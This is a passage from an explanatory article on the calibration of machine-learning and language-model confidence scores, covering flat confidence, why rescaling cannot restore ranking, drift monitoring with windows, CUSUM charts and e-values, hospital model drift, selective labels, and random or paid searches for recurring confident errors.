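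Whether a model passes also depends on where the analyst divides high confidence from low. If the analyst splits the invented model's answers at 95 instead of 50, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence falls from 96% to 67%, while the share of right answers given with low confidence rises only to 14%, so the model passes. Cacioli found the same reversal in real data on 33 other models, most of them larger than the seven in the trivia study. With the split at 50, 24 failed, but at 90 or 95, 28 or 29 passed. The sensible choice is the threshold the operator will use, fixed before looking at the results.

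A model can pass the test and still give confidence scores that aren't very useful. An operator who reviewed every answer that the invented model gave with confidence below 95 would check 100 answers and find 50 of the 150 errors. The error rate among the answers accepted without review would be 25%, compared with 30% among all answers.

Accurate models are hard to screen because they make few errors. These rules require at least 35 errors to establish the pattern, even if the model is highly confident in every one. In a test where models could keep or withdraw each answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers. This looks like blanket confidence, but 24 errors are too few to be sure.

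### Why rescaling can't restore an ordering

Recalibration replaces each confidence figure with another, so it is a function $f$ of the original confidence $c$. For any two cases $i$ and $j$,

$$c_i = c_j \;\Rightarrow\; f(c_i) = f(c_j)$$

If all 400 answers in the top row of the table had a confidence of exactly 95%, the best recalibration would change it to 75%, since 300 were right. This would remove the overconfidence but wouldn't distinguish the 100 wrong answers from the 300 right ones. In Murphy's split of the Brier score, recalibration can reduce the reliability term to zero but can't raise resolution. Cacioli concludes that rescaling confidences afterwards can't recover information that the model never output.

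An operator needs information beyond the stated confidence to separate the 400 answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) compared several sources of such information for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions.

| Signal | AUROC | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 | One answer |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.701 | Token probabilities |
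| Probe of the internal state | 0.619 to 0.837 | Access to the model and labelled examples |
| Number of right answers in ten samples | 0.999 | Ten answers and the answer key |

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is right. The probe worked best on a middle layer. The model therefore held much more information about its errors than its stated confidence reflected. Zhao and colleagues found that stated confidence depends largely on the answer already chosen, which is one possible reason for this gap.

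An operator couldn't reproduce the 0.999. Cacioli explains it by saying that questions the model gets right in all ten samples are almost always right on another attempt, but counting the right answers requires the answer key. Without it, an operator can measure only how well the samples agree, which misses errors that the model repeats. Gemma got all ten samples wrong on 36% of 2,000 other questions.

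Token probabilities are the easiest alternative to obtain if the provider releases them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared them with stated confidence for five small models on difficult ten-option questions. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.625 with stated confidence and 0.085 with token probabilities. But for Gemma-3-4B, token probabilities still had an ECE of 0.497, and on easier questions neither signal was consistently better. These figures measure the level of confidence, so they don't show that token probabilities rank answers better.

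Changing how a model is asked for its confidence sometimes makes the scores more informative. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that confidence separated right from wrong answers modestly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On a measure where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 went from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, the models still clustered near the top. In a reanalysis of 11 older models on ten benchmarks, Cacioli found that 19% to 60% of model-benchmark combinations failed the screen at a threshold of 90, depending on which of 17 prompting methods was used.

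Results in the trivia study were worse when the models expressed confidence in phrases instead of numbers. They had to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompt asked for a class for "the answer above" without explanation, so the models may often have left out the answer itself. If so, the low accuracy reflects a flaw in this prompt rather than a problem with phrases in general.

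Developers can also train a model to state better confidence, but some of the training examples must have low confidence targets. Cacioli trained Gemma on targets based on how many of its ten sampled answers to each question were right. The preregistered version used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second version, designed after this failure, used all the questions and reached 0.774. After this training, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5 or 95. Its answers were right 77% of the time when it stated 95 and 22% of the time when it stated 5.

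Replacing 95 with 77 and 5 with 22 would make these figures calibrated and keep their ordering, so rescaling works here. This also shows that a model can convey useful information with only two values. But the training reduced accuracy from 57% to 50%, and nobody has yet repeated the second version.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models also favour a few round numbers, but their confidence values better separate right answers from wrong ones. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common confidence values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. AUROC was still 0.74 to 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of exactly 100, and 79% of those answers were right.

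*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports results for the 33 models mentioned above on up to 1,500 exam questions each. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of its answers, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss-20B scored 0.793 and its larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.649.

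AUROC often rises from one model generation to the next. This can happen because the newer model expresses more doubt about its errors, or because it makes fewer confident errors. To distinguish between these explanations, Cacioli looked at questions that the older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

| Older and newer model | AUROC | Errors the newer model corrected | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
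|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 83% of 321 | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 35% of 80 | −7.9 points |

Gemma's improvement came mainly from better answers. The fall in its confidence on the remaining errors could be due to chance, and the newer version's average confidence was 91 on questions that only it got wrong. Opus corrected fewer errors but became less confident in those that remained. Because the errors were selected for high confidence, some later fall was likely in both pairs. An operator who relies on a confidence threshold to catch errors benefits more from a change like Opus's.

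Some recent models often report low confidence on difficult tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 17% of the time, and its average confidence was 15%. It gave 18% of its answers a confidence of at least 25%, and 76% of those were right, compared with about 4% of the rest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, but its average confidence was 43%. A model that reports low confidence on a task this hard may rarely do so on other tasks.

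Models also tend to lower their confidence too little when tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they started, to estimate their chance of completing computer tasks. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, both models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points.

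The spread of confidence also differs between models on the same task. On Sánchez's financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, while Claude Fable 5 rated 26 of its 123 answers below 90. Of those 26, 69% were right, compared with 95% of its other answers.

### Checks that need no labels

An operator can look for flat confidence without knowing which answers are right. The simplest check is a histogram of the confidence figures, with a separate bar for each value, because a single bar for 90 to 100 would look the same whether the model gave one of those values or all eleven. One very tall bar, like the one at 100 for Gemma 3 1B, is the warning sign.

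The number of distinct values is useful but can be misleading, because a model may use most of them only once or twice. Entropy, calculated from the share of answers at each confidence value, takes this into account. With base-2 logarithms, an entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equally common values. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17 values, but its entropy of 0.95 bits is equivalent to only about two. Llama 4 Maverick had the widest spread, with 28 values and an entropy of 1.88 bits, equivalent to about four.

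Default values inserted by software must be removed before checking for flat confidence. The first version of the atlas reported that GPT-oss-120B had unusually variable confidence and an AUROC of 0.530, but 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence figures were a default of 50 that the software inserted when it couldn't find a number. On the 518 usable answers, AUROC was 0.800. A small change in the prompt's wording can also make confidence figures hard to extract. With one version of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's answers on one dataset.

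The operator can also plot the spread of confidence over time, for example as each week's standard deviation or the share of answers with the most common confidence value. Unlike detecting a change in calibration, this doesn't require outcomes. A sudden narrowing may come from a new model version, a changed prompt, a software fault or a run of easier cases. Separate plots for each kind of case help because confidence can vary overall and still be flat for one kind, such as a single layout.

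None of these checks can show that variation in confidence is related to accuracy. A system that attached random confidence scores to its answers would still have a broad histogram, many distinct values and a steady spread.

Deliberately unanswerable questions are a stronger test, because the operator knows that confidence ought to be low. A quarter of the 200 questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used were unanswerable, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner was on 1 April 2026. The models generally lowered their confidence to about 25, the percentage chance of guessing correctly among four options. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess, which may have made the test easier to pass.

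A model can pass this test and still be badly overconfident elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25 or between 80 and 100. It was slightly underconfident on the unanswerable questions, but its overall Brier score of 0.367 was the worst of the 15 models, mainly because it was overconfident on questions about physical situations and the exact words of well-known books.

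For the invoice system, an operator could submit pages with the total blacked out. If the confidence stays at 0.95, it doesn't depend on whether the page contains the answer. If the confidence falls, the system may still report 0.95 on layout X, because those pages do contain a total and the system reads the wrong number.

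## How do operators detect miscalibration in a running system?

A calibration test before launch covers only the cases available at the time. Suppliers later redesign their invoices, hospitals change their procedures and vendors release new model versions, so an operator has to keep comparing confidence with accuracy on new cases.

To compare confidence with outcomes, operators need a record of each prediction, its confidence, the model version and, once it is known, the outcome. If accuracy falls on the day of an update, the version record helps identify the likely cause. Operators should also record when each outcome arrived and why someone checked the case, since both can bias the result.

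### A window of 200 cases

The simplest test takes the most recent cases with known outcomes and compares their average confidence with the share that were right. If the model is calibrated and the $n$ cases are independent, the difference between the two averages zero, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(1-c_i)}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of case $i$. With 200 cases at confidence 0.95, this is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 0.015. If accuracy falls to 0.90, the gap is 3.2 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. If it falls to 0.94, the gap is only 0.65 standard errors, and a calibrated system would do at least that badly in about 30% of windows.

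Suppose an operator checks windows of 200 cases, expects 10 errors in each, and raises an alarm at 17 or more. A calibrated system triggers the alarm in 2.4% of windows, a system with an accuracy of 0.90 in about 79%, and a system with an accuracy of 0.94 in about 10%. A fall in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.94 amounts to two standard errors only after about 1,900 cases.

A recurring confident error can lower accuracy by only one percentage point. If a new layout makes up 1% of invoices and the system misreads every one, accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.94. A window of 200 invoices would contain about two with the new layout.

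Longer windows detect smaller changes but react more slowly, because old cases stay in the average. If accuracy suddenly falls from 0.95 to 0.90, a window of 1,900 cases that includes 200 from after the fall still has an average accuracy of about 0.945, only one standard error below 0.95. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the same tradeoff for patients with COVID-19 and uses a window of 2,000 patients to update its models. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) notes that operators can also define a window by time, but then the standard error changes with the number of cases each week.

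Cases are often not independent. If ten invoices from one supplier share a layout, the model tends to read all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly, so 200 readings from 20 suppliers can contain much less information than 200 readings from 200 suppliers. The formula then gives a standard error that is too small.

### Calibration intercept and slope

Researchers who test clinical risk scores usually summarise calibration with two numbers. They fit a line between the predicted risk $p$ and the observed frequency $q$, after converting both to log-odds:

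$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a calibrated model, the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1. Analysts often fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, so that the intercept measures whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall. An intercept of −0.4 then means the true odds are about two thirds of the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of about 14%.

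A calibration slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.7, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 82%, and a predicted risk of 10% to an actual risk of 18%. For a model with two classes, temperature scaling changes only the slope.

The calibration intercept and slope respond to different changes. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patient populations in which the event became steadily rarer or more common. Without updates, the model's intercept moved further from 0 at each check, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. An operator who watched only the slope would have missed the drift. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found an intercept of 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without retraining.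 If the slope is 1, an intercept of 0.321 means that the odds of admission were about 38% higher than predicted.

In other cases, operators can detect miscalibration from the calibration slope. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from a new location. The model's AUROC was close to 0.90, but its slope was 0.304, and only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

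Fitting an intercept and a slope takes fewer cases than plotting a calibration curve, which *Calibration* (2019) says requires a large enough sample. But both numbers are averages. In version B of the invoice system, the intercept is 0 despite the errors on layout X, and nobody can estimate a slope because the confidence never varies.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

The 2.4% false alarm rate applies to a single check. If the company verifies 200 new readings every day and tests each day's batch, it can expect about nine false alarms a year from a calibrated system. With a moving window, consecutive checks share most of their cases, so false alarms come in clusters, but the chance of at least one in a year is still far above 2.4%. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold and Henzi, 2021) points out that the usual tests are valid only if the analyst fixes the evaluation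 period in advance.

Factories have long had the same problem with quality checks, and their solution is the control chart, which plots a statistic over time together with the limits of its normal variation. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend that hospitals use control charts too. The designer chooses limits that keep false alarms acceptably rare while detecting real changes as early as possible.

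A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small pieces of evidence across batches instead of judging each batch separately. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) presents one designed for calibration.

1. Choose the size of fault to detect. If the odds of a right reading halve, from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, accuracy falls from 0.95 to about 0.905.
2. Score each verified reading by how much more likely its outcome would be with the fault than without it, on a logarithmic scale. A right reading scores ln(0.905/0.95) = −0.049, and a wrong one scores ln(0.095/0.05) = 0.644.
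3. Add the score to a running total, but reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit.

While the system is right 95% of the time, the scores average slightly below zero and the total keeps returning to zero. If accuracy falls to 90%, the total rises by about 0.02 per reading on average. By a standard approximation, a limit of 4.6 gives one false alarm in roughly 8,400 readings, the same rate as the 17-error rule applied to separate batches of 200. The chart would detect the fall to 90% after about 190 readings on average, compared with about 250 for the batches. This modest gain depends on designing the chart for a fault close to the real one.

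A study of doctors' scan orders also supports using charts that accumulate evidence. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared four charts in simulations. A weighted moving average detected excess scans soonest, and a chart based on each period's data alone took longest.

When confidence varies between cases, a fixed limit no longer gives a constant false alarm rate, so Franck and colleagues calculate a new limit at each step. They simulate thousands of sets of outcomes as if the model were calibrated, then set the limit so that only a small, chosen share of the simulated totals exceeds it.

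The researchers set a 1 in 200 chance of a false alarm at each step, and calibrated models ran for an average of 205 to 234 steps before one occurred. When the researchers doubled or halved the odds or the slope, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 14 to 43 steps. The probabilities in these tests were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes detection easier. A case with confidence 0.95 provides less than a third as much information about a halving of the odds as a case with confidence 0.5, so a highly confident system needs more verified cases to detect the same change.

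Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on an image classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals. They trained and recalibrated it without any pictures of birds or planes, then monitored it on 3,500 pictures of the familiar kinds. From picture 3,501, half the pictures showed birds or planes. The chart raised an alarm at picture 3,533, after about 16 of the new kind.

Detection was fast, but the chart received the true label of every picture immediately, and new kinds of picture made up half of the stream. Franck and colleagues acknowledge that detection may take longer if new kinds appear only occasionally. Detection also depended on which fault a chart was designed for. Each of the four charts was designed for a different fault, and only two detected the change.

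The intended rate of false alarms also assumes that the model starts out perfectly calibrated. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) tested a CUSUM designed for a 10% chance of a false alarm on data that didn't change. A logistic regression model came close to 10% when the chart measured changes in risk directly. A model made of decision trees reached 19% because it was not perfectly calibrated, even after recalibration. The extra alarms reflected real miscalibration that was already there when monitoring began.

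### Sequential tests with e-values

An e-value measures the evidence against calibration and remains valid however often the operator checks it. The operator can build one by multiplying the same ratios the chart uses. For the invoice system, the e-value starts at 1. Each correct reading multiplies it by 0.905/0.95, or 0.952, and each wrong one by 0.095/0.05, or 1.905. If the system is calibrated, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.952 + 0.05 × 1.905 = 1, so the product has no tendency to grow.

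By Ville's inequality, such a product has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. An operator who raises an alarm when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life, even when checking after every reading. The table shows the e-value after 200 readings.

| Errors in 200 readings | Accuracy | Standard errors below 0.95 | E-value |
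|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 17 | 0.915 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 61 |

Seventeen errors would trigger the window rule but not this test, which requires stronger evidence because the operator can check it at any time.

A long record of good calibration makes the test slow to detect a later failure. After 1,000 readings at an accuracy of 0.95, the e-value is below one millionth. If accuracy then fell to 0.90, the e-value would take about 830 more readings to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. An operator could start a new e-value each quarter and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) suggests plotting the e-value over time, because a rising line indicates a period of miscalibration even when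 the e-value is still low.

### Drift in hospital models

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented example of drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports results from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of death of 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while 2.8% died.

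Even the initial gap takes about 940 operations to reach two standard errors. The national data, at roughly 30,000 operations a year, would contain that many within two weeks, but a hospital with 500 a year would need almost two years. Pooling data between hospitals can therefore make detection much faster when they all have the same problem.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

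| System | Slope: validation, first 6 months, later | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1 to 3 days |
| B, sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 3 to 14 days |
| C, diagnosis | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D, risk from scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 7 to 30 days |

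Calibration worsened over the first three months, with the slope falling by an average of 0.08 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.11). AUROC fell by 0.01, with an interval that included no change. An operator who watched only AUROC would have noticed the problem later, especially for systems A and B. System D is a partial exception because its ranking also weakened substantially.

The study has one author and covers one organisation. It was retrospective, so the three months measures when the drift became visible in hindsight, not when staff noticed it. System A made about 12 predictions per patient, and predictions for the same patient are not independent. If the analysis treated them as independent, its intervals are too narrow.

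In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) applied an automatic detector to ten years of surgical data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three models on data from 2013 operations to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. A calibration curve updated automatically as new outcomes arrived, and a drift detector called Adwin monitored the calibration errors. Adwin keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part, so the window shortens after a change and lengthens in stable periods.

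The detector led to recalibration of all three models in the first year of monitoring. By the end of 2023, the researchers had recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Four of the twelve recalibrations came in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study doesn't report a detection delay, which can rarely be measured on real data because nobody knows exactly when the drift began.

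Recalibrating on the whole population didn't fix the results for every group. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both without closing the gap. A group that makes up a small share of the cases has little effect on an alarm based on overall performance.

*Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) adapts the CUSUM to search for groups in which a model is miscalibrated. The method estimates how large the model's error is likely to be on each case, sorts the cases by that estimate instead of by date, and looks for a point in the order where the actual errors change. Operators don't have to list the groups in advance, but the method still needs outcomes from a group to detect a problem there.

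### Late outcomes

Operators of an advertising system learn within seconds whether a user clicked, but a hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis. When outcomes take time to arrive, the early ones can be misleading. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of 1,000 patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and 50 have returned by day 10. An analyst who counts only the known outcomes gets a readmission rate of 100%, and one who treats everyone else as not readmitted gets 5%. The analyst should compare predictions with outcomes only for patients who left at least 30 days ago, so the newest usable evidence is always a month old.

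The total delay is the wait for an outcome plus the time needed to collect enough cases. If a clinic has 20 cases a day and each diagnosis takes eight weeks, filling a 200-case window with cases from after a change takes more than nine weeks.

Late outcomes also cause a mathematical problem for e-values. A forecaster who predicts inflation a year ahead makes several forecasts before learning the result of the first, and one price shock can make them all wrong. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the simple product of e-values then loses its guarantee. A modified stopping rule or an adjusted product restores the guarantee, but the adjustment makes the test much worse at detecting miscalibration.

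### Estimating accuracy from confidence alone

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so an operator could estimate accuracy without observing outcomes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that this fails when the model is overconfident, so the analyst first has to correct the confidence using labelled data. It also argues that existing methods work poorly when one class is rare, as in many medical data sets. In its comparison, a method that combines several confidence scores gave the most accurate estimates.

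*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data and doesn't require calibrated confidence. The analyst chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the accuracy estimate. In experiments with damaged images, newly collected data sets and unfamiliar subgroups, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

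The assumption behind it follows from counting the cases on each side of the threshold:

$$\text{estimate} - \text{true accuracy} = \text{share wrong and above} - \text{share right and below}$$

The analyst's choice of threshold makes the two shares on the right equal on the labelled data. The estimate is accurate on new data only if they stay equal. They can stay equal when pictures become blurred, if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

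Confident errors on a new pattern break the assumption that the share of readings above a confidence threshold tracks accuracy. Suppose an invoice-reading system is 95% accurate, and 95% of its readings are above the threshold. Invoices in a new layout then replace 4% of the usual ones, and the system misreads every new one with confidence above the threshold. True accuracy falls to 0.96 × 0.95, or 91.2%, but the share above the threshold, which serves as the accuracy estimate, rises to 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04, or 95.2%.

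Versions A and B of the invoice system produce identical confidence figures, so no other method that uses confidence alone, including the checks for flat confidence, can solve this problem.

### Disagreement, changed inputs and rules

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can reveal errors that the first model's confidence doesn't. If two models read different totals from an invoice, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of invoices, their error rates add up to at least 10%. A rise in disagreement is a useful warning sign. But the disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit on errors, because both models can make the same mistake. The experiments on shared errors described earlier had very different results, so an operator should measure how often the two models make the same mistake on its own cases before relying on their agreement.

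Operators can also monitor the inputs, which Feng and colleagues recommend when outcomes are slow or difficult to obtain. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late data were more closely related to worsening calibration than changes in the patients were. When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, such signals explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration slope, while patient characteristics explained 5% to 7%. These are associations, and a third factor could have caused both the missing data and the drift.

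Operators can also look for signs of miscalibration without outcome data by tracking the number of alerts. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospital then temporarily switched it off.

An input alarm doesn't always mean that the model has got worse. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used monthly control charts to follow a model that predicts blood culture results, over 3,035 emergency visits. The share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its control limits, but AUROC and the Brier score did not. With so few visits a month, a small loss of performance could have gone unnoticed. A model can also get worse without triggering an input alarm. If a hospital adopts a new treatment, patients with the same data may be at lower risk than before, and a chart of the inputs won't show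 it.

Simple rules can catch confident errors. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) describes checks that developers write on a model's inputs and outputs, such as one that flags an object in a video when its predicted class keeps changing. These checks found high-confidence errors that monitoring based on uncertainty would miss. For invoices, a rule could require that the subtotal and tax add up to the total. If the system reports the subtotal as the total on layout X but reads the tax correctly, the check will fail on every taxed invoice with that layout. But someone has to think of the rule first, and a wrong total can still pass if the system also misreads the subtotal or tax so that the sum matches.

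### When people check only doubtful cases

Every test that compares confidence with outcomes assumes that the verified cases represent the rest. But many operators verify only the low-confidence cases they send to a person. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines selective labels as outcomes known for only some cases because of an earlier decision. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from lending, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation. A bank, for instance, doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

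Suppose an invoice system reads 9,000 invoices with confidence 0.98 and 1,000 with confidence 0.7, and is calibrated at both levels. A person checks the 1,000 and corrects the 300 errors expected at that confidence. The 180 errors among the 9,000 go unnoticed. Then invoices in a new layout replace 400 of the 9,000, and the system misreads all of them.

| | Before the new layout | After it |
|---|---|---|
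| Errors at confidence 0.7, all found | 300 | 300 |
| Errors at confidence 0.98, none found | 180 | 572 |
| Accuracy if unchecked readings count as right | 97% | 97% |
| True accuracy | 95.2% | 91.3% |

The company's records look the same before and after the change. The verified readings contain no confident cases, so a window test, a CUSUM or an e-value based on them would show perfect calibration in both periods.

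Selection can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk of a heart condition, so that 50 have it. Doctors test the 200 who look most unwell and find 40 of the 50. The rate among tested patients is 20%, so the model appears to underestimate the risk by a factor of four. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes this kind of bias for a model that predicts acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, where the decision to test depends partly on clinical information that the model doesn't receive.

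If the choice of which cases to verify depends only on information the model has, calibration on the verified cases is still a fair guide to calibration on similar unverified ones, according to *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022). But in the paper's simulations, a simple analysis of the verified cases made the model's discrimination look up to 20% worse than it was, which the paper suggests could lead a team to abandon a useful model.

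*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) assumes that outcomes are usually missing. In its data-labelling tests, the true label becomes known only when a human annotator checks the case. The tasks include judging the political leaning of news articles, using GPT-4o's verbalised confidence.

Analysts can correct for selection by weighting each verified case by one divided by its chance of being checked, so an error found among cases with a 1 in 50 chance of review counts as 50 errors. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* recovered the figures for the full population this way, after adding a random element to the alerts so that the chances were known. The correction can't work for cases with no chance of review, because they have no verified outcomes to weight. Unless the operator also reviews some confident cases at random, it has no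 verified outcomes that could reveal a confident error like the one on the new layout.

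## How are recurring confident errors found and corrected?

The simplest way to find a recurring confident error is to check a random sample of the cases that the operator would otherwise accept without review. This doesn't require a theory about where the errors are. A person works out the right answer for each sampled case and notes what the model's wrong answers have in common.

### How many cases to review

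If a pattern makes up a share $g$ of the confident cases, the chance that a random sample of $n$ cases includes it at least once is

$$1-(1-g)^n$$

Layout X makes up 4% of the invoices, so a random sample of 74 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A pattern that makes up 0.4% needs a sample of about 750. In general, a pattern that makes up a fraction $g$ of cases needs a sample of about $3/g$. By the same approximation, if a person checks 300 random confident readings and finds no errors, a pattern that the system always misreads probably makes up less than 1% of all confident readings.

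One example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, because a misread invoice has a layout, a supplier, a currency and a print quality, and the error may have nothing to do with any of them. A second error with the same layout is a clue, but it could be a coincidence, since one error in five is random in version B. With 25 equally common layouts, two random errors share a layout 4% of the time, and three share one 0.16% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three invoices with layout X, the company has to review 156 readings. For a pattern that makes up 0.4% of readings, it has to review about 1,570.

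After two or three similar errors, it takes less work to test directly whether layout X is causing them. The company can pull ten more invoices with that layout and ten from the same country with other layouts. If the system misreads all of the first ten and none of the second, the layout is the likely cause.

Spreading the sample across suppliers also helps find small error patterns. If each of 1,000 suppliers sends ten invoices, a random sample of 1,000 invoices misses any given supplier about 35% of the time. Taking one invoice from each supplier gives a sample of the same size that includes every supplier.

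A language model's uncertainty is little help in finding its recurring confident errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on questions containing words with a special local meaning, without giving the definition. On 456 questions, stated confidence and disagreement among ten answers each separated DeepSeek V4 Flash's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.62. When a common word had a new meaning, stated confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

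### Paying people to find confident errors

When important errors are rare, reviewers have to check a very large number of random cases to find one. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. If 1 page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one it missed.

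Their 2011 system paid online workers to look for such pages instead. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, with larger bonuses for more confident mistakes. Trusted reviewers confirmed the true labels.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours for a result and couldn't tell whether they were doing well, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech that it had missed. The researchers then made finding missed hate speech a separate task.

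In the final version, the hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of a sample drawn evenly from all confidence levels. An adult content classifier was wrong on over 25% of submitted pages and 16% of the comparison sample. A quarter of the errors that workers found were made with 100% confidence, while most errors in the comparison sample were low-confidence predictions.

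These rates probably overstate the method's efficiency. Workers saw the classifier's prediction before submitting a page, and any failed attempts they chose not to submit weren't counted. The rates also don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

More usefully, the errors the workers found formed patterns. A new model trained on some of these errors classified the rest well, but did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample. Training on the comparison sample gave the opposite result. The two methods therefore found different kinds of error, and an operator has reason to use both.

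A paid search depends on what the workers think to try. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives them a starting point. Its method learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, then presents them to workers as a challenge. A clerk who read the rule "the last amount on the page is the total" might immediately think of layout X.

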